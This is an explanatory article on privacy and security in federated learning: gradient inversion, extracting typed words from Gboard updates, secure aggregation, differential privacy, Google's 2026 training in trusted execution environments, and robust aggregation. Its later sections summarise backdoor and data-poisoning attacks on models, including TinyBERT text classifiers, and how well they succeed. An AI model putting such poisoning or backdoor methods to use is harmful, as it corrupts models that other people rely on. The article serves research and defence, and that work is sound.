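Many successful attacks relied on simplified networks or training conditions. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested five modern image networks at their normal resolution and made the attacker's task easy by using a single image per update and a known label. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one network, and traces of colour or pure noise from the others. In an older, smaller network, the attack's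 success depended on the order of operations within each block.

These results apply to a coordinator that follows the protocol and an attacker with no model of what such images usually look like. GradViT, an earlier attack that used such a model, recovered images from a similar type of network. Valadi and colleagues also leave open whether their findings apply to other kinds of data. They mention a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The project was not extended after the data protection authority concluded that the model weights might expose patient data.

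A keyboard is much more vulnerable than an image classifier, because the words a user types are also the answers the model learns to give. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app and trained it on American text messages. The model's last layer has one bias for each of the 9,502 entries in its dictionary. Training generally raises the biases of words the user typed and lowers the rest, so the direction of each change reveals which words were typed. After training on a single six-word sentence, exactly six entries stood out. The attack worked about as well on 256 sentences as on 16. Its main limit was that names and slang outside the dictionary showed up only as "unknown".

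To recover the word order, Suliman and Leith had the updated model build sentences from the recovered words and kept those that the update had made much more likely. This worked best after 50 or more passes over the data and only sometimes after a single pass. They simulated the phones rather than intercepting real updates, but a server that receives individual updates has everything the attack requires. Adding noise to each update helped only when there was enough to substantially degrade the model.

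### Secure aggregation with cancelling masks

Secure aggregation prevents this attack by hiding individual updates from the coordinator. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes the basic scheme, in which each pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. In this example, the masks are 7 for clients 1 and 2, −2 for clients 1 and 3, and 4 for clients 2 and 3.

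| Client | Private value | Mask of 1 and 2 | Mask of 1 and 3 | Mask of 2 and 3 | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +7 | −2 | | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | −7 | | +4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | | +2 | −4 | 2 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The coordinator receives 8, 2 and 2, from which it can compute only the total of the private values, 12. In practice, every parameter has a mask, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. This makes every masked value equally likely, whatever the private value was.

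If client 3 drops out before sending anything, the coordinator gets 8 + 2 = 10, although the remaining private values add up to 8. Client 3's masks would have cancelled the extra 2. To allow for dropouts, each client beforehand splits the secret used to generate its masks into pieces and sends them, encrypted, to the other clients. A set number of pieces is enough to rebuild the secret, and fewer reveal nothing about it. The remaining clients send the coordinator their pieces of client 3's secret, and the coordinator uses them to calculate the missing masks and remove the extra 2.

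But client 3 may only have been slow. If its message arrives after the coordinator has rebuilt client 3's masks, the coordinator can calculate 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, which is client 3's private value. *SAFELearning* (2021) explains how a second, individual mask prevents this. Each client adds an individual mask to its update and distributes pieces of that mask as well. The survivors reveal the shared masks of clients that dropped out and the individual masks of clients that reported, but they must never reveal both for the same client.

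A dishonest coordinator could try to obtain both by telling some clients that client 3 had dropped out and others that it had not. According to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), one of the original protocol's five message exchanges was a consistency check. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) proved the protocol secure against both honest-but-curious and malicious servers, whichever clients drop out.

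The production system that Bonawitz and colleagues described used four exchanges within each training round: two to set up the secrets, one to upload the masked updates and one to remove the masks. Phones had to stay connected through several of these exchanges, but 6 to 10 per cent dropped out in ordinary use. If a phone left during the first two exchanges, its update was left out of the sum. If too few phones remained for the last one, the whole sum was lost.

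The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of clients. A hundred clients form 4,950 pairs, and 6,500 form more than 21 million. Google therefore limited each secure sum to hundreds of phones and combined the sums of several groups without further masking. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that a newer protocol greatly reduced the computation and communication. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that training with secure aggregation was still notably slower.

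### Differential privacy

Even a perfectly hidden update can leave traces in the finished model, which Google sends to millions of phones. Differential privacy limits those traces. Its central guarantee is that the result should be roughly the same with or without any one person's data (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *How to DP-fy Your Data*).

Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data, and let M be the training method. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

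P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much more likely one person's data can make any result. The second number, δ, allows for a small probability that this limit fails. Google uses a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Suppose an attacker is 50 per cent confident that a certain person's data was used to train the model, and then studies the model. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 means that this confidence can rise to at most 73 per cent. With an ε of 8.9, it could rise to 99.99 per cent, so the guarantee alone rules out very little. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) calls an ε of 10 reasonable and an ε of 1 strong, and cites research suggesting that models are often more private than their worst-case guarantees imply.

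Gboard's training achieves differential privacy in two steps:

- Clipping limits the length of each phone's update, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a limit of 5, an update of (12, 16), which has a length of 20, shrinks to (3, 4).
- Noise then hides what remains. The coordinator adds a random number to every parameter of the combined update. Gboard's noise has a standard deviation of seven times the clipping limit, or 35 in this example.

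The noise on each parameter is therefore typically much larger than anything one phone can contribute. The model still learns patterns common to thousands of phones because their contributions add up.

The guarantee covers everything a phone contributes to a model. Protecting single sentences would be much weaker, since people may type the same address or password many times. For anyone with one phone, protecting the phone amounts to protecting the person, but someone who types on two phones gets less protection.

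### DP-FTRL and the spacing of participations

Many differential privacy guarantees depend on choosing clients at random for each round, because an observer then does not know who took part. Google could not choose phones this way because they become available when their owners plug them in. In 2020, it trained a Spanish model with clipping and noise but did not publish a formal guarantee. DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which Google put into production in 2022, does not require random selection.

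DP-FTRL adds noise to sums of updates over blocks of rounds. The blocks are individual rounds, successive pairs, successive groups of four, and so on, doubling in size. To obtain the total after seven rounds, the coordinator adds the noisy sums for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7. That total contains three portions of noise, compared with seven if the coordinator had added noise to each round separately. After 2,047 rounds, the total contains 11 portions instead of 2,047.

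Xu and colleagues measure the result in zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. Its privacy budget, ρ, limits the distance between the distributions of models trained with and without one person's data. (In formal terms, their Rényi divergence of order α must not exceed ρα for any α above 1.) The advantage of zCDP is that the costs of several noisy sums simply add up. For normally distributed noise, each sum costs:

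ρ = (largest possible contribution)² / (2 × standard deviation of the noise)²  × 2

With noise at seven times the clipping limit, one update adds 1/98 to the privacy loss for every sum that includes it. Two updates from the same phone in the same sum add four times as much, because the phone's contribution doubles and the formula squares it. Spacing a phone's participations far apart therefore reduces the privacy loss, because they share fewer blocks.

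The German next-word model trained for 930 rounds. No phone took part more than four times, and any phone that took part again did so at least 212 rounds later. The table compares this participation pattern with two others.

| Participations of one phone | Cost in units of 1/98 | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| One, in round 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Four, in rounds 1, 213, 425 and 637 | 47 | 0.48 |
| Four, in rounds 1 to 4 | 140 | 1.43 |

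In the second row, the four updates fall into separate blocks for all eight block lengths up to 128 rounds, which adds 4 × 8 = 32 units. Two updates share a block of 256 rounds, so that length adds 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Three share a block of 512 rounds, which adds 9, and the fourth adds nothing at that length because training ends before its block is complete. The total of 47 units gives a ρ of 0.48, the value that Xu and colleagues published for this model. Four updates in consecutive rounds would give a total three times as large.

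Google enforced the spacing by making each phone wait a set time before it could take part again. For Spanish in Spain, the wait was 24 hours in 2022 and 144 hours in 2023. The shortest gap grew from 313 to 526 rounds, and ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35. Small populations limit this approach. At 6,500 phones per round, a million phones last only 153 rounds before some have to take part again. Portuguese in Portugal, with an estimated 830,000 phones, had a shortest gap of 54 rounds and a ρ of 1.86, the weakest guarantee that Xu and colleagues list.

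### The published guarantees

The dated guarantees below come from accounts by Xu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Xu and Zhang. All ε values are for δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Date | Models | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Spanish in Spain | ρ = 0.81, ε = 8.9 |
| May 2023 | More than 20 language models | ρ between 0.2 and 2 |
| June 2023 | US English, with secure aggregation | ρ = 0.25 (1.31 without it) |
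| February 2024 | More than 30 language models | ε from 0.994 to 13.69 |

The improvement for US English came from fewer rounds and wider spacing between each phone's contributions, since secure aggregation does not itself lower ρ. The strongest guarantee, an ε of 0.994, applied to the Portuguese model for Brazil and a Spanish model for Latin America. For the Brazilian model, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round, let each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds, and used a newer version of the algorithm, MF-DP-FTRL. In Spain, that version alone lowered ε from 5.37 to 3.42.

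The differential privacy guarantees reduced quality only slightly. In five European countries, the rate at which users picked the suggestions rose by 3 to 8 per cent when the new models replaced older ones based on word counts. In the US, where they replaced neural networks without differential privacy, this rate fell by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent, while accuracy rose slightly. Training first on public web text saved about 1,000 rounds, but the guarantees do not cover the people who wrote that text.

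Each guarantee covers only one model. In Germany, phones could also help train the model that re-ranks candidate words, and that model had a ρ of 0.89. Privacy losses under zCDP add up, so a phone that helped train both models has a combined ρ of up to 1.37, and later versions add to that. The published figures also leave out the privacy loss from a modest amount of preliminary tuning.

### What users and outsiders could check

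Users could turn off federated learning in Gboard's settings. Google published the code that connected phones to the training service, its implementation of DP-FTRL, and the software that calculates the privacy guarantees. Researchers could also inspect the app, as Suliman and Leith did.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Google's training service did not log individual updates or give anyone access to them, and it discarded network addresses before combining the updates. Access controls and code reviews enforced these rules within Google. But, as with the noise, a phone could not confirm that the server followed the rules or ran the published code. Zhang and colleagues described outside verification as a future goal.

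Secure aggregation did not fully solve this problem. Suliman and Leith point out that clients rely on Google's own infrastructure to confirm that the other clients are genuine. A dishonest operator could invent 99 of the 100 clients in a group, subtract their updates from the sum and recover the one real update.

### What each method leaves exposed

Secure aggregation hides each phone's contribution but reveals the total. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) gives an example from the search for new words. Each phone enters words missing from the dictionary into a coded table, and secure aggregation adds the tables together. The coordinator cannot tell who typed a word, but it can read every word in the total, even a username or card number that only one person typed. Secure aggregation also does not stop the finished model from memorising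 such text, and it makes harmful updates harder to find.

Gboard's server added the noise for differential privacy only after receiving the phones' updates, so the noise protected the finished model but not the updates in transit. In February 2024, Xu and Zhang named only two next-word models that also used secure aggregation, US English and Spanish in Spain. The Brazilian model, which had one of the strongest differential privacy guarantees, was not among them. Differential privacy also does not hide what many people have in common. If a thousand employees type the code name of a secret project, the model may learn it without violating the guarantee for any of them.

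Phones can add the noise themselves, so users do not have to trust the server to do it, but this requires far more data. Sun and Sun describe a system that finds new words one letter at a time. Each phone votes on the next letter of a word whose beginning is already known to be common, and adds noise to its vote. Each additional letter required votes from 500,000 users. The words found this way made up only 16.8 per cent of missing words in English and 17.5 per cent in Indonesian, and the method works less well for languages with fewer users. For those languages, Google began testing trusted execution environments, the technology behind its 2026 system.

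## Google's phone keyboard in 2026: training in sealed servers

Google first used trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Gboard to find new words. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reported that the method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The earlier method, in which every phone added noise to its own votes, took weeks. In the new method, phones encrypted the words and uploaded them, and a program inside the TEE counted them, added noise to the counts and dropped every word whose noisy count fell below a threshold. The guarantee was an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, per phone per week. If δ is ignored, an attacker who is 50 per cent confident that a certain phone contributed can become at most 75 per cent confident from the results.

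In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described how Google had extended this approach to training Gboard's language models, and Google announced the system on 2 October. For these models, phones now upload encrypted training examples instead of computing updates, and servers do the training.

### How a phone can trust a server

The processor isolates a trusted execution environment (TEE) from the rest of the server and encrypts its memory, which is meant to keep out even the operating system and the machine's administrators. Google's system uses the TEE technologies built into AMD processors (SEV-SNP) and Intel processors (TDX).

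Isolation is of little use unless the phone can also verify which program is running inside the TEE. TEEs can prove this through attestation, which *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes as a chain of measurements. The processor computes a hash of the first piece of software that starts. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. That first piece of software then computes the hash of the next, and so on up to the application. The processor signs the result with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. Google publishes the source code and build instructions, so anyone can compile the code and check that it produces the same hash.

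A phone cannot check every server that will later handle its data, since some of them may not even be running when it uploads. It therefore checks a single key management service, which checks the others. The data reaches the model in these steps:

1. Preparation. The phone selects the data that the training task needs.
2. Checking the key service. The phone downloads a public encryption key. The key management service, which itself runs in TEEs, holds the matching private key. The phone checks the service's attestation and looks for its software in a public transparency log.
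3. Checking the access policy. This document names every program that may ever process the data. It too must appear in the log.
4. Upload. The phone encrypts its data, binds the access policy to it and uploads both. It then has nothing more to do.
5. Decryption. A server TEE asks for the keys. The key management service hands them over only if the hashes of the TEE's software match those in the policy.
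6. Training. A root TEE runs the program and passes some of the work to other TEEs, after checking their attestation as well.
7. Release. The root TEE gives Google versions of the model to which the program has added noise.

### What the access policy fixes and what it leaves open

The policy for a training task contains the full text of a Python program and the hashes of the software that runs it. In Daly and colleagues' sample policy, the program stops with an error if the privacy budget ρ would exceed 0.58. The operator cannot later replace the policy with a less strict one, because the encryption ties the original policy to the data.

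The log, called Rekor, is public and built so that nobody can change an entry undetected. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the log prevents the operator from giving different phones different policies. It also lets people without a participating phone see which programs are in use.

A log exposes a bad policy but does not stop anyone from publishing one. If Google published a program that added too little noise, phones would still upload data unless their own checks rejected it. Eichner and colleagues claim only that users and auditors could detect such a policy, which requires someone to read the log.

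Some of the processing can also remain secret. The operator can load settings while the program runs, and a task's author can keep private how the program transforms each person's data before training. The differential privacy guarantee still holds if the secret step handles one person's data at a time and keeps nothing from one person to the next, because the program treats each result as one person's contribution and limits it accordingly. A secret step that saw a thousand people's data at once could return a thousand copies of one person's text, and the noise would then be far too small to protect that person. An auditor can therefore establish how much the model may reveal about any one person without learning everything it was trained to do.

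### Releases, crashes and repeated noise

Any number that leaves the TEE, even a technical setting, can reveal something about people's data. Cheu and colleagues give an example from Google's analytics system, which automatically limits how many categories each person's data may count towards. It sets the limit near the 83rd percentile of what people contribute. Suppose that Alice's data falls into either one category or two, the second of which is embarrassing. A dishonest operator mixes her upload with 99 invented ones, of which 82 fall into one category and 17 into two. The 83rd smallest of the 100 values then equals Alice's, so an exact limit would reveal whether her data falls into the embarrassing category. The system therefore adds noise to the limit as well.

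Adding noise inside a TEE also protects against the attack on secure aggregation in which the operator fakes every client but one. The program adds the full amount of noise regardless of who else takes part, so Alice's privacy guarantee holds even if all the other clients are fake.

An operator could still weaken the noise by repeating a computation. Averaging the results of four runs of the same round, each with fresh noise, would halve the noise. This is a practical problem because somebody has to restart the program after a crash. The key management service therefore records each program's progress, and the root TEE can release a result only by updating that record in the same step.

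Daly and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains for 1,000 rounds. It saves encrypted recovery data after every round and releases a noisy model after every tenth. If it crashes during round 206, a new TEE may resume from the data saved after any round from 200 to 205. It is not allowed to resume from an earlier round, because it would then release the model of round 200 a second time with different noise. This rule keeps the restart from using additional privacy budget.

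The operator must not be able to reset the record either. The key management service runs on several TEEs, which hold copies of the keys and the records in memory. Anyone who restarts them all to erase the records also erases the keys, and the uploads become unreadable.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) discusses two drawbacks of systems of this general type. The system cannot continue if most of the machines fail at once, and users have to trust the large amount of code that coordinates the copies. The paper's alternative computes updates on the phones and gives the server one small TEE. In each round, randomly chosen clients check the server's proof that it is continuing from the latest state. The chance that a forged proof passes can be as low as one in a hundred million. For a keyboard, losing the keys may be tolerable, since phones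 could presumably upload fresh data.

### Coverage, privacy and speed

Daly and colleagues compare how many phones each system reached when training a Japanese language model. The old system trained the model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point during that time, only 8.5 million, or 24 per cent, contributed. The server never gave work to 20.5 million of the others, and the remaining 6.5 million received work at least once but never completed it.

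In the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and then trained on all of them. The six days cover only data collection, so they cannot be compared with the 38 days of training. Interruptions caused few phones to fail because preparing an upload takes much less work than training. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

The new system also uses the phones more evenly. The old coordinator was more likely to select phones that were often available, or available when few others were. The new program has all the uploads before it starts, so it can plan when to use each one. At 6,500 uploads per round, 3,000 rounds require 19.5 million contributions. Each of the 17.8 million uploads is therefore used once or twice, with about 2,740 rounds between repeat uses.

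This spacing also improves privacy under DP-FTRL. Daly and colleagues compare the two systems after 5,000 rounds of training an English model. The noise multiplier in the last row is the strength of the noise relative to the limit on each phone's contribution.

| English model, 5,000 rounds | Training on phones | Training in TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Most contributions from one phone | 8 | 3 |
| Shortest gap between them, in rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
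| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

For the same guarantee, the old system would have needed 85 per cent more noise.

Google then tested English models in live use, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best model trained in TEEs had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model after adjusting for different versions of the algorithm. Training in TEEs took three weeks instead of two months. Results were neutral for typing speed and for how often users changed the keyboard's suggestions. The test showed a tighter privacy guarantee at about the same quality, although Daly and colleagues also write of better accuracy in general.

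A standard formula converts ρ into the more familiar ε:

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

At Google's usual δ of 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) is 23.03, which gives:

new model: 0.215 + 2 × √(0.215 × 23.03) ≈ 4.7

old model: 0.641 + 2 × √(0.641 × 23.03) ≈ 8.3

These values are slightly too high because the formula gives an upper limit. For the older Gboard model with the weakest guarantee (ρ = 1.86), it gives 14.9, whereas Daly and colleagues reported 13.69 in 2024.

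The threefold reduction in ρ thus cuts ε by less than half. An attacker who starts 50 per cent confident could reach 99.1 per cent under the new guarantee and 99.98 per cent under the old one, so neither rules out much on its own. An ε of 4.7 is well above the value of 1 that Xu and Zhang call strong, and Google's old system had already trained a Brazilian model with an ε just below 1. Outsiders can now check how the program enforces the guarantee, which is a bigger advance than the lower ε.

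Google tried only one configuration per model, so better settings might reduce the privacy loss further. Daly and colleagues recommend stopping training just before some phones have to contribute once more, because the noise required jumps at that point. By the figures above, the Japanese model trained for about 260 rounds beyond it.

### What remains unsolved

The system has so far trained models of at most 10 million parameters. Moving training to servers removed the limits of a phone's memory and processor, but much larger models may require TEEs with graphics processors, as well as faster communication between machines. Running a finished model is easier than training one. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a language model with 4 billion parameters sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic inside a TEE.

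Side channels are the most serious weakness. A side channel leaks information through the way a computation runs, such as its timing, the size of its encrypted messages or the parts of memory it uses. Eichner and colleagues describe one in AMD's memory encryption. Writing the same value to the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so the host machine can detect whether a value has changed. An attacker might use such clues to discover an encryption key or the random noise, which they could then subtract from the released model.

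Programs can disguise their memory use by randomising it, but this slows them down considerably. Eichner and colleagues did not include this protection in 2024, and Cheu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their system did not yet prevent leaks through side channels. In 2026, Daly and colleagues still noted known limitations of current TEEs. Google's design also does not cover physical attacks on the hardware, and it assumes that the processor's manufacturer does not collude with the operator.

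The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not what they contain. If the program hid which uploads it used, choosing them at random could strengthen the guarantee without more noise. Daly and colleagues suggest either shuffling the uploads verifiably or having the program request more uploads than it uses.

Expiry dates are also enforced only on a best-effort basis. The key management service erases each key after a set time, which makes the data encrypted with it unreadable. But a TEE has no reliable clock and depends on the operator for the time. Phones can detect a badly wrong clock when they upload, because the key they receive will have already expired or not yet be valid. After the upload, however, a dishonest operator could hold the clock back and keep the data readable for longer. Eichner and colleagues left for future work a way for phone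 owners to delete data they had already uploaded.

Key expiry also limits honest operators. If keys last 30 days and collecting the uploads takes six, 24 days remain for training. Waiting for more phones leaves less time to train on their data.

### Adding up data without decrypting it

Google has a defense against side channels for collecting statistics, but not yet for training models. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, so their system keeps each phone's data encrypted even inside the TEE. Google is introducing the system to measure how well the classifiers work in SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device protection against unwanted content.

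The older mask-based form of secure aggregation required phones to stay online for several exchanges. The new protocol needs only one message from each phone that contributes data. In a much simplified version, each phone adds a secret key to its value:

| Phone | Private value | Secret key | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| 2 | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Sum | 12 | 65 | 77 |

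The server adds up the messages and gets 77. If it is given the sum of the keys, 65, it can subtract to get the total, 12, but it can't calculate any of the private values. In the real protocol, small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, and the result includes noise for differential privacy. Each phone serves on a committee only occasionally. The TEE proves that the server is running the published protocol, and the encryption still protects individual values if the TEE fails.

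This works because the statistics can be computed from sums alone. Gboard's training program, however, has to read each example to calculate how the model should change, so it decrypts the text inside the TEE. In principle, the new protocol could add up updates computed on phones, but the 2026 system was designed so that phones would not have to compute them. Gascón and Raykova are looking for ways to support more kinds of computation.

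### Whether this is still federated learning

The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz and colleagues, defines federated learning as keeping each client's raw data where it is and having the client send only updates. Gboard's 2026 system does not meet that definition. It was designed for one that Daly and colleagues proposed in 2024, which is based on clients' control over their data and its uses and does not specify where the computing takes place.

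The argument for the change is that keeping data on the phone was only a way to protect it, and an incomplete one. Keyboard updates can reveal the words someone typed, and in the old system nobody outside Google could check that the server added noise. A phone can now check which programs may use its data before it uploads anything, and outsiders can examine how those programs protect the data. Daly and colleagues also argued in 2024 that calling a system federated learning had never been enough to describe its privacy.

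One objection to this system is that the phones no longer do any of the training. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described federated learning in Gboard as a way to keep typed text on each user's device. Someone who accepted it for that reason might well object to uploading the text, however well encrypted. Uploaded text can leak through a flaw in a server's processor, a risk that doesn't exist if the text never leaves the phone. An attacker who had copied both the encrypted data and the keys could also still read the text after Google's copies had expired.

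Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) make a similar distinction for AI features in messaging apps. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, they consider these features less concerning when all the computing happens on the device.

The new definition also covers systems that closely resemble central training. Eichner and colleagues suggest that organisations could send their data to a central TEE instead of each training on its own machines. This could count as federated learning if the organisations controlled which programs were allowed to run, even though one program would train on all the data in one place.

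Google does not yet fully meet its own definition. In 2024, Daly and colleagues wanted users to be able to choose which tasks to support, or to let an organisation they trust choose for them. They also wanted access to uploaded data to be revocable immediately or to expire after a short time. Their 2026 account describes a general opt-out, public policies and best-effort expiry. Google also supplies the software that checks the policies on the user's behalf. The software's code is public, but phones, unlike the servers, do not attest to what they are running.

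The old Gboard system met the 2019 definition but gave users little control over what happened on the server. With the new system, users can see more of what the server does, but they have to send it their text. The 2024 definition is therefore a better test of privacy than of how a system works, and Gboard's users can no longer tell from the term "federated learning" alone whether their typing stays on the phone.

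### What a dishonest phone can still send

Google presents the new design mainly as a privacy improvement, but it probably also makes some kinds of poisoning harder. This is an inference from how the system works, since Daly and colleagues report no tests with phones that send malicious data.

In the old system, an attacker who controlled a phone could send any update, even one that no text could have produced. Gboard's clipping limited the size of the update but not its direction. In the new system, the phone sends only training examples, and the program in the TEE computes their effect on the model. This rules out model poisoning, but data poisoning is still possible, for example by uploading thousands of invented sentences that all recommend the same product.

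OpenFL, a federated learning system from Intel, can run training in TEEs on the clients' machines rather than on the server, so that the server can verify the training code before accepting an update. Both approaches protect the computation, but neither shows that the training examples are genuine.

The attacker also can no longer tailor each contribution to the current model, because every phone uploads its data before training begins and cannot change it afterwards.

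Other features help the attacker. The old server never gave work to most available Japanese phones, whereas the new system used every upload that arrived before training. Cheu and colleagues note that the key management service does not keep out data from fake clients. Differential privacy protects genuine users from being exposed by such clients, but an attacker who controls enough phones can still use false data to influence the model heavily.

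Google's engineers also cannot look through the uploads for suspicious text, because encryption hides everyone's data, including an attacker's. The training program could screen the examples inside the TEE, for instance by discarding near-identical sentences from many phones. But the access policy fixes the program before the upload. Engineers who think of a better filter after an attack can use it on data already collected only if the original program allowed for such a change.

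## Poisoned updates tested under realistic conditions

Researchers have proposed many rules for filtering out malicious updates, mostly for coordinators that can see individual updates, but they disagree about how badly real federations need these rules. In 2026, Chen and colleagues studied this question with TFLlib, a software framework that simulates attacks under conditions closer to real use.

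### Averages, medians and Krum

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data send updates for a single parameter. Four are honest and send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.3. The fifth is an attacker and sends 8.8, which raises the average of all five to 2.0. The attacker can choose any average it wants. To move it to −1, for example, it would send −6.2. Adding honest clients does not prevent this, because the attacker can send a larger number.

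Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Below, n is the number of updates and m is the number of malicious updates the operator expects.

- The median is the middle value of the sorted updates. The coordinator works it out separately for each parameter.
- The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It drops the m highest and m lowest values and averages the rest.
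- Krum compares whole updates. For each one, it adds up the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest others. The update with the lowest total becomes the result, and Krum discards all the rest.
- Norm bounding clips every update to a maximum length, as Gboard does for differential privacy, and then takes the average.

With m = 1, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update of 0.2 scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The updates of 0.1 and 0.3 score 0.05 each, 0.6 scores 0.25 and 8.8 scores about 139. Krum returns 0.2, which has the lowest score.

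Now suppose the fifth client is a hospital that treats a rare disease, and its honest update is 1.8. The average of 0.6 would give its patients their proper weight. The table compares the two cases, using a norm bound of 1.

| Rule | Attacker sends 8.8 | Honest client sends 1.8 | What the rule discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.00 | 0.60 | Nothing |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 | All values except the middle one |
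| Trimmed mean | 0.37 | 0.37 | The fifth update and the honest 0.1 |
| Krum | 0.20 | 0.20 | Four of the five updates |
| Norm bounding | 0.44 | 0.44 | The part of the fifth update above 1 |

Every robust rule treats the hospital the same way it treats the attacker. Norm bounding at least lets the hospital keep some influence, but only by allowing the attacker the same amount.

### What robustness costs without an attack

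In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of these rules on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with non-IID data spread over 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm bounding all reached 86.6 per cent, and the median reached 84.2. Krum reached only 46.9 per cent because it uses one client's update per round. Multi-Krum, which selects several updates by Krum's rule and averages them, reached 86.2.

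So some robust rules barely reduce overall accuracy. The overall figure could still hide a loss for clients with rare data, just as the average perplexity in Meta's experiment hid most of the harm to people with slow phones.

Dang and colleagues review experiments in which Krum, the median and related rules became much less accurate when data was severely skewed. Bucketing is a partial remedy. The coordinator first averages small random groups of updates, so the values it compares differ less. The review also describes a study in which skewed data weakened some backdoor attacks but made defences that looked for overfitting less effective, because honest clients overfitted to their own data much as malicious ones did.

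### How the TFLlib study worked

Chen and colleagues argue that most research on poisoning gives the attacker too much power. Many experiments let malicious clients take part in every round, see honest clients' updates, or make up 20 to 50 per cent of clients. Clients in these experiments also tend to have similar data, identical devices and reliable connections.

Their own simulations used 100 clients, of which the coordinator picked 10 at random in each round. Between 1 and 10 clients were malicious. These could share information with each other but could not see honest updates. The coordinator used FedAvg without any defence. The six tasks covered images, text and tables:

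| Dataset | Content | Model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | ResNet18 | 2,000 |
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters, divided by writer | ResNet18 | 2,000 |
| AGNews | News articles, sorted by topic | TinyBERT | 500 |
| IMDB | Film reviews, positive or negative | TinyBERT | 500 |
| Purchase100 | Shopping histories | Small neural network | 500 |
| Texas100 | Hospital discharge records | Small neural network | 500 |

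The study tests only models that sort inputs into categories, so it does not cover text generators or the harms specific to them, such as a chatbot that stops refusing dangerous requests.

Each task ran under two conditions. In the practical condition, clients had different mixes of categories, those with slow devices trained less, and those with poor connections were more likely to miss the deadline. The ideal condition removed these differences, except that FEMNIST was still divided by writer.

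Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on images and four of them on text and tables. A backdoor's success rate is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Most earlier studies reported this rate for the last round only, but Chen and colleagues averaged it over the last tenth of training and also measured how much it fluctuated. If a backdoor worked on 90 per cent of such inputs in one round and 10 per cent in the next, the old measure would give 90 or 10 depending on when training stopped. The new measure would give an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 40.

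### What the attacks achieved

Several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets under ideal conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended heavily on the attack and the task.

The attacks lost the most effectiveness on tabular data. On the hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase, which targets unusual inputs, stayed effective throughout, while the other three did much worse. On the shopping histories, one attack succeeded with a particular number of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Adding malicious clients did not reliably make an attack stronger.

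On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates, though the rates on CIFAR-10 fluctuated considerably. EdgeCase on the hospital records and the stronger attacks on text were more worrying because they had high success rates and did little damage to ordinary accuracy. An operator who tested only overall accuracy would probably release the poisoned models.

Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimate the risk of poisoning. Their results support this for backdoors on some tasks, but not as broadly as they state it. They give random client selection as one of the reasons, but the experiment does not show how much it weakens an attack. By their description, malicious clients were subject to random selection in both conditions, which differed only in data, devices and connections.

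The threat model also rules out enlarging an update before sending it, on the grounds that this visibly damages the model. Model replacement, one of the attacks, depends on enlarging updates, so its poor results on the tables may be due more to this rule than to differences between clients.

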